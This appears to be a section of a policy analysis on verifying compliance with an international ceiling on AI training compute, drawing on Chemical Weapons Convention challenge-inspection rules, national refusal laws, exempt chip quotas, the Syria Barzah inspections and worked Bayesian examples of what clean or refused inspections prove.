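| Signed reports from chips | Which code and data the chips used | Certificates | Partly available, but probably breakable |

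### What must be there before an accusation

If an accusation concerned the previous summer, a gateway, power meter or current sensor that arrived with the inspectors would be too late to record what happened. The agreement would therefore have to require these devices in advance, along with the regular hashes, the random draw of checkpoints and the reference recordings that inspectors witness.

The replay cluster could come later. Two racks weigh about three tonnes and need roughly 190 kilowatts, including cooling, which a 25-megawatt site can easily supply. But State B would want to examine the machines for hidden transmitters, and the inspectors would want to watch them from the factory onwards. Neither task would fit into an 84-hour inspection. It would be better to prepare the clusters beforehand and store them in the country under both sides' seals. Both sides could also approve the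 replay software in advance and practise with it on harmless work.

Replay would have some value even if State B had never sealed its logs. To disguise the forbidden run, State B would need records of 6.9 million chip-hours of other work that would pass a replay. In most cases, the only sure way to produce those records is to do the work. In the 120 hours between notice and entry to an undeclared site, the cluster could do less than 2 million chip-hours of it. About 14 percent of the log would still be false, and replaying 20 samples would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding some of the false records.

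Training records may be easier to fake. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might construct results that pass a partial replay without doing the full computation, and inspectors would need further tests to detect this. State B could also claim that the chips had been idle, which would leave nothing to replay. The electricity company's records could expose a false claim, because leaving the chips idle for a fifth of the time should have lowered the site's average power use by up to 5 megawatts.

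State B's best cover would be real work from another cluster, copied into this one's log. If both clusters had sealed their logs as they worked, comparing them in the replay room would reveal the same job in both. A hidden cluster would have no sealed log to compare. But if State B had a hidden cluster large enough to produce 6.9 million chip-hours of cover work, it could have carried out the forbidden run there instead.

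## Classified workloads and the legal limits on access

Even a test that gives inspectors only a yes or no requires State B to load its records. State B may refuse because the records belong to an intelligence agency, or because the cluster belongs to a company with constitutional rights against searches. Research on AI verification has often left out this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess the technical feasibility of each mechanism but not legal and sovereignty disputes. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the problem in paragraph 41 of Part X.

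### What paragraph 41 allows

Paragraph 41 of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the inspected state to allow the greatest possible access. The state may limit that access to meet constitutional obligations on property rights or searches and seizures, or to protect national security, but not "to conceal evasion of its obligations".

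Outsiders can read a state's constitution to check whether it protects a warehouse owner from searches, but they have no comparable text for national security, where the state itself decides what is necessary and the inspectors cannot overrule it. The state can limit what inspectors see on either ground, but it must still provide access within 108 hours of their landing. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the treaty's annexes have the same legal status as its main articles, so this deadline, which is set in an annex, is equally binding.

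Suppose State B covers 128 of the example cluster's 256 racks and says that an intelligence agency uses them to analyse intercepted phone calls. Those racks can supply 17.7 million chip-hours in 90 days, enough for two and a half forbidden training runs. Inspectors could check the claim only by seeing the intercepts or the code, which an honest agency would also hide.

The covers are therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inspectors start with a 20 percent suspicion, and that an innocent government would cover the racks 80 percent of the time and a guilty one 90 percent. Seeing the covers should raise their suspicion only to 22 percent. They would learn more from what State B does next, since paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to clear up the concern another way, and an innocent government has more reason to look for an alternative.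 If an innocent government failed to offer a useful alternative 20 percent of the time and a guilty one 80 percent, a failure alone would raise the suspicion from 20 to 50 percent.

AI also makes it harder to protect a secret without hiding a violation. A state can hide a radar workshop and still give inspectors access to a sarin reactor, because the two are separate. A military training run above an agreed ceiling would be both a genuine secret and a violation. Under a rule like paragraph 41, State B could not use the run's secrecy as a defence, but only State B would know that the rule applied.

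### Search warrants in the United States

The U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Convention subject to 28 conditions. The last required the President to certify that, if a site's owner refused a challenge inspection, the government would obtain a criminal search warrant before inspecting. The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* turned this condition into law.

Under the Act, the government first asks for consent from the owner or whoever is in charge of the site, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the site has to report under the Act and that the OPCW selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, the government needs probable cause to believe that someone has broken the Act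 or is breaking it. It must give the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons and specify which areas, records and samples the inspectors want to examine. Anyone who obstructs an authorised inspection risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison.

There is a good argument that the United States' use of warrants fits the treaty, because paragraph 41 expressly mentions searches and seizures. Australia also uses warrants. Its chemical weapons law (Australian Government, 2014) includes offences relating to telephone warrants, which could help when the deadline is short.

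A state can request a challenge inspection on much weaker grounds than an American judge would accept for a warrant, and it may withhold its intelligence. If the owner refuses and the judge finds no probable cause, the inspectors cannot enter, even though the treaty requires access. They could still watch the exits and take samples at the perimeter, and the government could argue that this counts as another way to clear up the concern. The warrant rule is therefore compatible with the treaty as long as the requesting state has strong evidence and shares it.

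State A's evidence might not establish probable cause to search the example cluster. Thermal images, a 25-megawatt load and chip deliveries are all consistent with a lawful data center, so probable cause would depend on a whistleblower whom State A does not want to name. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by making registered clusters subject to routine inspections, including automatic ones when too many chip-hours are unexplained. An administrative warrant might be enough for those inspections. Inspecting an unregistered cluster would still require probable cause, but images and delivery records are much better evidence that a building holds thousands of undeclared chips than that those chips trained a forbidden model.

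The Act also bars inspectors from examining financial, sales, personnel and research data unless the Convention requires otherwise. At an AI company, "research data" could cover most training logs, so an AI treaty would have to name the records its inspectors need.

### The president's power to refuse

Section 307 of the Act (section 6727 in the U.S. Code) lets the President refuse a request to inspect any American facility after deciding that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. It does not require the President to obtain a judge's approval or offer inspectors an alternative. No president has had occasion to use it against a challenge inspection.

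*Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2003) describes the dispute over this clause, which is meant to protect national security. The Convention's supporters object that the treaty contains no right to refuse an inspection, so using the clause could put the United States in violation. They also fear that its mere existence will encourage other countries to pass similar laws.

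Defenders can answer that the President does not have to use the power, so having the law does not by itself break a promise. Any use of it must also be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", which a president could read as a ban on using it to hide such weapons. Paragraph 41 itself also recognises national security.

The critics have the stronger case. Paragraph 41 lets a state protect secrets during an inspection but does not let it cancel the inspection. The US government's own analysis describes the duty to accept an inspection as unconditional. Under international law, a state generally cannot use its own legislation to excuse a treaty breach. Paragraph 41 makes some allowance for constitutional obligations, which supports the warrant rule but not section 307, an ordinary statute. Without section 307, a president could still cover equipment or admit one inspector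 at a time to protect a secret laboratory.

The Senate's condition on samples is less drastic but also hard to reconcile with the treaty. It required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. President Clinton did so in 1997 (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997), and the 1998 Act contains the same ban. Laboratories in the United States could still test the samples, and keeping them in the country would help protect trade secrets. But the treaty relies on independent laboratories to convince the accuser, who may doubt a result if every laboratory is in the accused country.

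An AI agreement could work more easily under a similar ban. The proposed replay clusters would be inside the owner's data center, so the records would never need to leave the country. The ban would matter more for chips that inspectors wanted to take apart, since the inspectors would have to rely on a laboratory in State B.

The Convention forbids reservations, the formal exceptions that states attach when they join a treaty. The Senate asserted a constitutional right to make them anyway but did not exercise it, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's summary of the conditions. Congress then created an exception through ordinary legislation. To prevent this, an AI treaty could require each government to submit its inspection law to the other members before the treaty takes effect for that country.

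### India's version

India passed a similar law less than two years after the United States. Section 4 of *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets the government deny an inspection it considers against India's national security or economic interests. Chapter V also bans sending samples to foreign laboratories. The resemblance is consistent with the critics' fear that other countries would imitate the American law, but it does not prove that India did.

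India's grounds for refusal are broader because they include economic interests, but its clause covers fewer places. It applies to a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility", the Convention's term for a plant built or used to make chemical weapons. Read literally, the clause would let India keep inspectors out of a weapons plant but not a pesticide factory. To use it against a challenge inspection, the government would have to call the suspected site a weapons plant, which would concede much of the accusation, so a government that wanted to refuse would probably argue for a looser reading.

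In an AI agreement, a clause about economic interests would be even more dangerous than one about national security. Almost every large cluster has some economic importance, so a government could use the clause to refuse nearly any inspection.

### A commercial cloud with many customers

Suppose the example cluster belongs to a cloud company that rents its chips to thousands of customers. Under a law like the American one, the company could consent to an inspection or make the government seek a warrant. Inspectors might also need cooperation from a customer that held its own encryption keys, because the company could not open that customer's files. Cloud contracts could require this cooperation.

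The country where a data center stands, the operator's home country and the customers' countries can all claim legal authority over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them, or 48 percent by investment value. These figures are an initial estimate, since the study could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. State B might approve an inspection while the operator's home government forbids the company to hand over its logs. An AI agreement should therefore bind both governments to allow access. If the operator's home country were State A, inspectors would also need to make sure that State A, as the accuser, had not selected or altered the evidence.

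Companies may resist inspections before there is a treaty to enforce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared losing trade secrets. The US chemical weapons law lets owners sue the government if an inspection exposes their secrets, and once an owner presents a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. AI companies might want the same rule, although a stolen model could be worth far more than a pesticide formula.

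Even a list of customers and their chip-hours is sensitive. If a drug company suddenly rents half the cluster for a month, its competitors can guess that it is training a large model. The cloud company could replace the names with code numbers and show only how much each customer used. Suppose 3,000 small customers used a total of 5 million chip-hours over the 90 days. That is less than the 6.9 million needed for a forbidden run, so inspectors could skip their records and examine only the larger customers. If the chips might have run twice as fast, however, 3.5 million chip-hours would be enough, and inspectors would need to check the small accounts too.

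The totals matter because a developer trying to cheat could open several accounts. Three customers with 2.3 million chip-hours each might be one developer continuing the same training run. The replay cluster could compare their starting and final weights and report only whether the jobs were connected. The inspectors would need the customers' names only if the cluster found a connection.

### A government region cleared for secret work

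Some cloud companies run separate data centers for public agencies, called government regions, and staff them with people who hold security clearances. If the example cluster is in one of these, inspectors may need consent from both the company that owns the building and the agency whose data is inside.

The agency might not be able to obtain the company's consent in advance. The 1998 Act forbids the US government to require, as a condition of a contract, that a contractor waive constitutional rights for purposes related to the Convention. If an AI law copied this rule, the government might need a warrant to let inspectors into a building it uses. An AI law should therefore allow consent clauses in contracts for classified computing.

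The workload's size could reveal how much an intelligence agency depends on AI, and a sudden increase might give away an operation. A yes-or-no answer would reveal less, provided inspectors could not keep asking. By asking ten times whether the agency used more than a certain number of chip-hours, and halving the remaining range each time, they could narrow the total to about one-thousandth of the original range. The agreement should therefore specify the question in advance, for example whether any undeclared training run exceeded 10^25 operations.

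Inspectors with security clearances could check the few things that a machine cannot, such as whether a locked room contains more chips. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II*, each member receives the names and qualifications of proposed inspectors and can accept or reject them. State B could go further and vet engineers from third countries. It would have to do this before any accusation, since a background check could take longer than an entire inspection.

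Clearance gives State B some control over who inspects it. The US law requires the President to give great weight to any risk that an inspector poses to national security or "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection. A government with such power could reject the most capable engineers. To limit this power, State B could clear a pool of 20 people and let the inspectorate draw three by lot. If State B had secretly recruited two of the 20, the chance that at least one joined the team would be 28 percent, but the chance that both did would be 1.6 percent. Requiring two of the three inspectors to agree on each finding would make a false finding of compliance unlikely.

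The inspectors would go home knowing State B's secrets, and their own governments might press them to reveal what they learned. State B would probably accept inspectors from only a few friendly countries, and State A might not trust those inspectors. A team that included inspectors trusted by each side could help, but each side would have to accept people it would rather exclude.

### A military site

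If the armed forces own and run the cluster, no private owner can demand a warrant, so the defence ministry and the head of government would decide whether to admit inspectors. At a base abroad, the host country would also have to agree. Even confirming that the cluster exists might reveal where the armed forces run their AI systems and give an enemy a target.

Moving the cluster away from the base would protect everything else on the base. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers apart from sensitive military facilities and rate this as highly feasible within one or two years. They also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers, because an energy-intensive weather model running in the same building would make the site's power readings hard to interpret. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*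 includes a similar rule on other computer hardware.

Moving the example cluster to a new 25-megawatt site would cost about $250 million if a building with power and cooling cost $10 million per megawatt. Two months without the chips would cost another $47 million at $2 per chip-hour. The total is about 45 percent of the price of the cluster's hardware, so an agreement could apply the rule to new military clusters first.

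Separating the data center from the base would protect the base's aircraft and antennas, but the workload would still be secret, so the government would need the same yes-or-no tests and cleared inspectors as an intelligence agency would. Some chips would have to stay on bases or ships because they process data on site, and an agreement could exempt a limited number of them.

### Exempting a fixed number of chips

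Under an exempt quota, State B would declare a number of chips that inspectors could count but whose work they could not check. The quota would have to be small enough that the chips could not complete a forbidden run in a reasonable time. The table shows how long the chips in quotas of different sizes would take to perform 10^25 operations.

| Exempt chips | At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip | At twice that speed |
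|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 years | 25 years |
| 512 | 565 days | 283 days |
| 2,048 | 141 days | 71 days |
| 10,240 | 28 days | 14 days |

The draft treaty exempts clusters from monitoring if they are equivalent to 16 or fewer Nvidia H100 chips, each about as fast as a chip in the example cluster. That would be enough for a small system on a ship but probably not for a major intelligence agency. A quota of 512 chips, or eight racks, would give such an agency much more computing power but not enough to reach the ceiling within a year at the normal speed.

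The quota would have to apply to the whole country. Twenty bases with 512 chips each would have 10,240 in total, and if they could train a model together, they would need only 28 days. Inspectors would therefore have to count the exempt chips at every site and make sure that no fast cables connected them to other clusters. The agreement should also measure the quota by computing speed, so that replacing old chips with faster ones would not enlarge it.

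Better training methods would make any fixed quota more dangerous. By the draft treaty's estimate, the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Keeping the same margin would mean cutting a quota of 512 chips to 171 after one year and 57 after two. Armed forces would find it hard to plan around such cuts. The draft would instead restrict research into better methods, but that restriction would require far more intrusive checks.

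A quota suits a limit on training, but not a ban on particular uses of AI. Sixteen chips can run a large model trained elsewhere, so exempt chips could still run a forbidden military system.

### Whether secrecy would shelter the worst projects

The main objection to exempting classified work is that it would protect the projects that most need inspection. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the money for large clusters, a strong motive to build dangerous systems, and experience in keeping secrets. If classified clusters were exempt, State B could classify a prohibited training run and continue it.

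The draft treaty does not exempt classified data. Before any training run above 10^22 operations, its inspectors would examine the code and have supervised access to the training data, with records of who had seen what. They could not remove storage devices, and a government that withheld too much could lose permission for the run. Under these rules, State B could hide little about a declared project. For undeclared projects, the draft provides challenge inspections, but its council must approve them by consensus, and the council's initial members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own clusters, much as an American president can under section 307.

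The best reply to the objection is to let a state keep secret what a cluster computes but not how much it computes. Every chip outside a small quota would face the same checks, whether it belonged to a cloud company or an army. State B could keep its intercepts, code and weights in the replay room, but it would still have to show that no forbidden run had taken place. Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so many smaller secret projects would not need these checks.

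This would close most of the loophole, but rivals would learn roughly how much secret computing a government does, and foreign devices would have to operate inside its most sensitive buildings. Replaying very large training runs is also unproven, so an innocent agency might fail to clear itself and would then have to reveal more or remain under suspicion.

Whistleblowers could report violations that the devices miss, but people who work on secret projects risk prison if they talk. The agreement would need to protect anyone who reported a violation to the inspectorate, even if the report contained classified facts. Governments would dislike this because an employee could reveal a lawful secret by mistake.

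Some governments may find the terms too demanding and stay out. A broad exemption might persuade them to join, but then the agreement would mainly restrain companies and civilian agencies. As a temporary compromise, the agreement could start with a larger quota, such as 2,048 chips, and reduce it as the tests improve. At the normal speed, State B could then complete a forbidden run in 141 days without exceeding the quota, and the other members would have to accept that risk from the start.

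## Reporting the findings and judging compliance

Part X of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the team 72 hours after returning to its usual workplace from a challenge inspection to send the Director-General a preliminary report. The Director-General promptly forwards it to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Executive Council. The inspected state must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30.

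### What goes into the report

The final report contains the inspectors' factual findings about the suspected violation. It must also describe how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this allowed them to carry out their mandate. Without that description, readers could not tell whether inspectors who reported no sarin had searched every building or seen only three rooms.

The final report goes to every member of the Convention, so the inspected state may identify confidential information in the draft that is unrelated to chemical weapons. The Technical Secretariat should adopt the state's changes "wherever possible", but it makes the final decision, so the state cannot remove an awkward fact just by calling it secret. Details of the suspected violation go into an appendix that the Secretariat keeps under its own protection.

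This separation is harder at an AI site. The number of operations in State B's largest training run is a commercial secret, but also the central fact in State A's accusation. The inspectorate could state in the main report only whether the run was above or below 10^25 operations, and keep the exact figure in the appendix. The other governments would then have to trust the inspectorate's calculation.

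The Convention's deadlines would also be slow for AI. In the 30 days allowed for the final report, the example cluster could perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations, more than enough for another forbidden run. An AI agreement could keep meters and seals in place until the council decided the case, and require a temporary halt to large training runs if the preliminary report contained strong evidence of a breach.

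### Inspectors find facts, governments judge them

The inspectors leave the judgment of whether a state has broken the Convention to the Executive Council. Under Article IX, in the OPCW's official text, the Council reviews the final report and considers whether a violation has occurred, whether the request was within the scope of the Convention, and whether the requesting state abused its right to an inspection. The requesting and inspected states may take part in the review and submit their own assessments, and other members may send their views.

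The Convention is vague about who has the final say on compliance. Ralf Trapp, who advised its negotiators and later worked for the OPCW, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the Council's ability to settle matters of substance with a two-thirds majority that it does have this power.

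A requesting state can start an inspection with hardly any support, because blocking one takes 31 votes from the Executive Council's 41 members. A finding that the other state broke the rules needs 28 votes, so fourteen members can prevent it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

The Council usually tries to avoid such votes. *Confrontation at the OPCW* (Hart, 2018) describes a habit of seeking consensus, with official documents that hedge or leave out disputed points. Many governments also lack the expertise to assess the evidence and rely on the conclusions of others. Hart worried that majority decisions could cause enough ill will that some states would obstruct the organisation's ordinary work.

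If governments rather than inspectors judge compliance, inspectors can remain technical experts whom both sides admit, and governments can weigh intelligence that the inspectors never see. The drawback is that governments may not reach a decision even when the facts are clear. Trapp writes that the OPCW handled compliance problems well until the chemical attacks in Syria and the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, polarised its members.

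An AI agreement could reduce argument by specifying beforehand what each measurement would mean. According to Trapp, turning a legal question into a technical one requires a measurement that bears directly on the question, a method with a known margin of error, and criteria for interpreting the result that the parties have already accepted. Unlike a ban on "dangerous AI", a ceiling of 10^25 operations can meet these conditions if the agreement also defines how to count operations and how large a replay error to tolerate.

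### Remedies for a breach and for an abusive request

If the Council finds a problem, it can ask the state to correct it by a deadline. If the state does not, the Council can recommend that the Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, restrict or suspend the state's rights under the Convention. If a state seriously damages the Convention's purpose, the Conference can recommend that members take collective measures. Trapp notes that these do not include force, which only the UN Security Council can authorise. In the gravest cases, the Council or the Conference can take the matter to the United Nations.

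Syria is the main example of these remedies in use, although no challenge inspection led to them. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) recounts how, in July 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017;
- declare all its remaining chemical weapons and production sites;
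- resolve the open questions about its original declaration.

Syria did none of the three tasks. The following April, the Conference suspended some of its rights, to be restored only after Syria had completed all three. By January 2026 Syria had still not completed any, but it had a new, cooperative government. The Conference had also authorised the Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made". The Council did so in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

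Losing those rights for more than three years did not make Assad's government comply. Members of an AI agreement would need a stronger penalty, such as stopping sales of AI chips to the violator. They would also need a much shorter deadline, since the example cluster could complete five forbidden runs in 90 days.

Undoing the violation may be impossible. Inspectors could not confirm that State B had deleted every copy of a forbidden model. They could only check that its known clusters were not running it. By contrast, inspectors can count destroyed bombs. In September 2026, the OPCW confirmed that Syria's new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, as reported in Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

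The Convention is milder towards a state that abuses its right to request an inspection. The Council considers whether that state should pay some of the costs, which would do little to deter a rich government that wanted to see inside a rival's data center. An AI agreement could add compensation for the owner's lost computing time, or suspend the state's right to request inspections for a few years. Finding no violation should not be enough to trigger either penalty, because an honest suspicion can turn out to be wrong.

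### Barzah: clean reports and an air strike

The inspections of Syria's Barzah research center show how governments can read the same report in opposite ways. The Council ordered these inspections, which were not challenge inspections, in November 2016, after investigators had found that Syrian forces used toxic chemicals in three attacks. The decision (OPCW 2016) required two inspections a year at Barzah and two at a sister site, Jamrayah, with "full and unfettered access" to every building and room. It passed by 28 votes to four, with nine abstentions, according to Space War's *Watchdog slams Syria IS for toxic arms use*, and would have failed if one supporter had abstained.

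Syria had the first visit postponed on security grounds, so the inspections did not begin until 26 February 2017, 38 days after the OPCW gave notice. A challenge inspection would have had to start within five days.

OPCW's *First Inspections at the Barzah and Jamrayah Syrian Scientific Studies and Research* (2017) acknowledges that the inspectors did not see everything. Greengarden criticises the report for not explaining why they lacked the unfettered access that the Council had ordered. But the report describes the visit as an initial survey in which the inspectors chose the areas and entered every room in them, and it states that the measures to protect Syria's secrets did not impair the access they needed. By this account, access was partial because the inspectors covered only part of the site, not because Syria kept them out of areas they had chosen.

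The team took two samples at each site. Two laboratories found no scheduled chemicals in them, and the inspectors saw no activity inconsistent with the Convention. The OPCW finalised its reports on 2 June, almost three months after the visit.

A second round of inspections ended on 22 November 2017, and the samples reached the OPCW's laboratory 54 days later, on 15 January (OPCW 2018). In a challenge inspection, the final report would have been due more than three weeks before they arrived. These samples also contained no scheduled chemicals, and the inspectors again saw nothing inconsistent with the Convention.

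On 14 April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, including Barzah. Greengarden recounts that the Pentagon said the strikes hit the heart of Syria's chemical weapons programme, but scientists from Barzah told reporters that they had worked on medicines. One of them picked up a package of anti-venom from the side of the road.

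Syria's defenders took the two clean reports to mean that the strike had hit a civilian laboratory. The American position implies that the inspectors missed something, which is possible because Syria had 38 days to prepare for the first visit and the inspectors took only four samples from two research complexes. Greengarden adds that Barzah might have stored chlorine, which is not a scheduled chemical. He argues that a challenge inspection would have added an American observer and monitoring of the exits.

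Later inspections did not settle the matter. In late 2018 inspectors found construction under way at Barzah and took a sample that contained ethyl ethylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 chemical. The laboratories thought it could be left over from a Schedule 1 chemical that had reacted with water, according to Al-Bab's *outstanding issues fuel suspicion syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). The OPCW told its members that the sixth round of inspections, in November 2019, again found nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations. But in September 2020 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reported that Syria had still not adequately explained the chemical found at Barzah (L'Osservatorio's *Issues on Syria's chemical weapons programme must be resolved*, 2020).

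The sample makes the American suspicion more plausible, but it does not show that anyone was making weapons at Barzah in April 2018, because traces of nerve agents can last for years. In May 2026 the OPCW reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria (Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). This is strong evidence that Assad's government hid weapons from inspectors, but not that it hid them at Barzah.

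### Three specimen findings for the example cluster

State A has accused State B of using the example cluster to train a model with more than 10^25 operations between 1 June and 29 August, without declaring the run or obtaining permission. The inspectors' report could end with one of the following findings. Each heading is a conclusion a council might draw, while the finding under it contains only facts.

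**Cleared**

> The team counted 16,384 chips. Sealed logs account for 33.4 million of the 35.4 million available chip-hours. The team replayed 300 randomly chosen segments, and all matched the logs in content and duration. The largest logged training run used 2 × 10^24 operations. The unexplained 2 million chip-hours could have added at most 5.8 × 10^24 operations, even if the chips ran at twice the expected speed. State B gave the team all the access it needed.

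To justify this finding, the inspectors need a complete chip count, logs that State B sealed before the accusation, and replays that match those logs. They must also count the unexplained time as part of the largest logged run, because State B could have continued that run off the record. That run then totals 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the ceiling. If 1 percent of the log had been false, the 300 samples would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment.

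The finding clears only this site, since State B could have trained the model elsewhere. No inspectorate could have made this finding in late 2026, because nobody had yet shown that replay works for very large training runs.

**Breach shown**

> State B logged 14 separate training jobs between 3 and 26 June. Each job after the first started from the final weights of the one before. Together they used 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The team replayed 30 randomly chosen minutes of this work, and all 30 matched the logs. The inspectorate has no declaration or permission for a run of this size.

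Each job alone was below the ceiling, so the link between them is the crucial evidence. The replay cluster can confirm the link without revealing the weights. The agreement should already define a chain of jobs like this as one run, since State B might argue that they were separate experiments.

Only a careless or overconfident cheat would leave such a neat record. Inspectors might more often find false log entries, or weeks when the chips were recorded as idle but the hall drew full power. Either would show that State B had broken its duty to keep accurate records, but not necessarily that it had trained a forbidden model. A few failed replays would prove even less, since rounding differences or faulty equipment could explain them.

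**Unresolved because access was limited**

State B covered 128 of the 256 racks and declined to load their records into the replay cluster, citing national security. These racks could have supplied 17.7 million chip-hours, enough for two and a half runs of the alleged size. State B offered a view from the doorway and a written statement, but neither showed what the chips had computed. For the uncovered racks, the team accounted for 17.2 million of the 17.7 million available chip-hours and found no violation. The team could not fulfil its mandate for the covered racks.

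For this finding, the report must record what the inspectors asked for, what State B refused and what it offered instead. It should also explain why the missing access mattered. If State B had covered only two racks, the team might still have cleared the site, because those racks could have supplied fewer than 300,000 chip-hours, too few for the alleged run even at several times the expected speed.

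### Whether refused access should count against a state

No rule in the Convention makes refused access proof of guilt or requires the Council to ignore it. The inspectors describe the access they received, and governments draw their own conclusions.

The argument for counting a refusal against State B is that State B controls the evidence. If refusing had no consequences, every guilty state would refuse, and no inspection would find a violation that the state could hide behind a cover. Article IX also gives the inspected state "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". A state that makes no such effort has failed in that duty, even if the cover hides no violation.

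But the Convention expressly allows a state to protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. That right would offer little protection if other governments treated its use as an admission of guilt. An accuser could even request an inspection of an intelligence agency's cluster because it expected State B to refuse access, forcing State B to either expose its secrets or be judged guilty.

Both arguments have force, and how much a refusal should count depends on what the inspectors asked for. Covering racks is weak evidence, because most innocent governments with secrets would do it too. Refusing a replay that reveals only a yes or no is more telling. Suppose the Council starts with a 20 percent suspicion, and that 5 percent of innocent states and 80 percent of guilty ones would refuse such a replay. After a refusal, the suspicion should be:

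(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 80 percent.

These figures are invented, but they show another benefit of tests that protect secrets. An honest state has less to fear from such a test, so a refusal is more suspicious.

Even at 80 percent, one in five states that refused would be innocent, which is too many for the Council to declare that a forbidden run took place. The Council could instead set a short deadline for the test and treat continued refusal as a separate breach of the duty to cooperate, with its own penalty. It could then penalize State B for refusing without claiming to know what the chips had computed.

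### How much a clean result proves

A clean result is good evidence of innocence only if the inspectors would probably have found a violation if there had been one. If 50 of 100 accusations like State A's are true and the inspectors detect only 10 percent of real violations, they catch five guilty states and miss 45. The 50 innocent states also get clean results. Of the 95 states with clean results, 45 are guilty, so a clean result lowers the probability of guilt only from 50 to 47 percent.

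Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any starting point. If *p* is the suspicion before the inspection and *d* is the chance of detecting a real violation, the suspicion after a clean result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The formula assumes that an innocent state always gets a clean result. The table shows the suspicion that remains.

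| Suspicion before the inspection | 10 percent chance of detection | 50 percent chance of detection | 95 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 18 percent | 11 percent | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | 47 percent | 33 percent | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 89 percent | 82 percent | 31 percent |

A walk through the example cluster with the screens off might have a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation, since a rack that trained a forbidden model looks like any other. Sealed logs and replay could raise that chance towards 95 percent. Even at 95 percent, a government that was 90 percent sure of a violation beforehand would still see a 31 percent chance of one after an inspection that found nothing, and might reasonably ask for another inspection.

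The rule also helps explain the disagreement over Barzah. Suppose each of the two visits before the strike had a 20 percent chance of detecting a real violation. After two clean reports, a government that began 90 percent sure of Syria's guilt should still have been 85 percent sure, while one that began at 20 percent should have fallen to about 14 percent. Both could have accepted the inspectors' reports and still disagreed. The reports should have changed their views even less if the visits shared a weakness, for instance if Syria could use its advance notice to clear the same rooms each time.

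Inspectors should therefore report whether they found the alleged violation and how likely they were to detect it if it had occurred. In State B's case, they could calculate that likelihood for particular ways of cheating, such as logging a secret training run as answers to users. The council would still have to judge whether State B might have used a method that nobody had thought to test.
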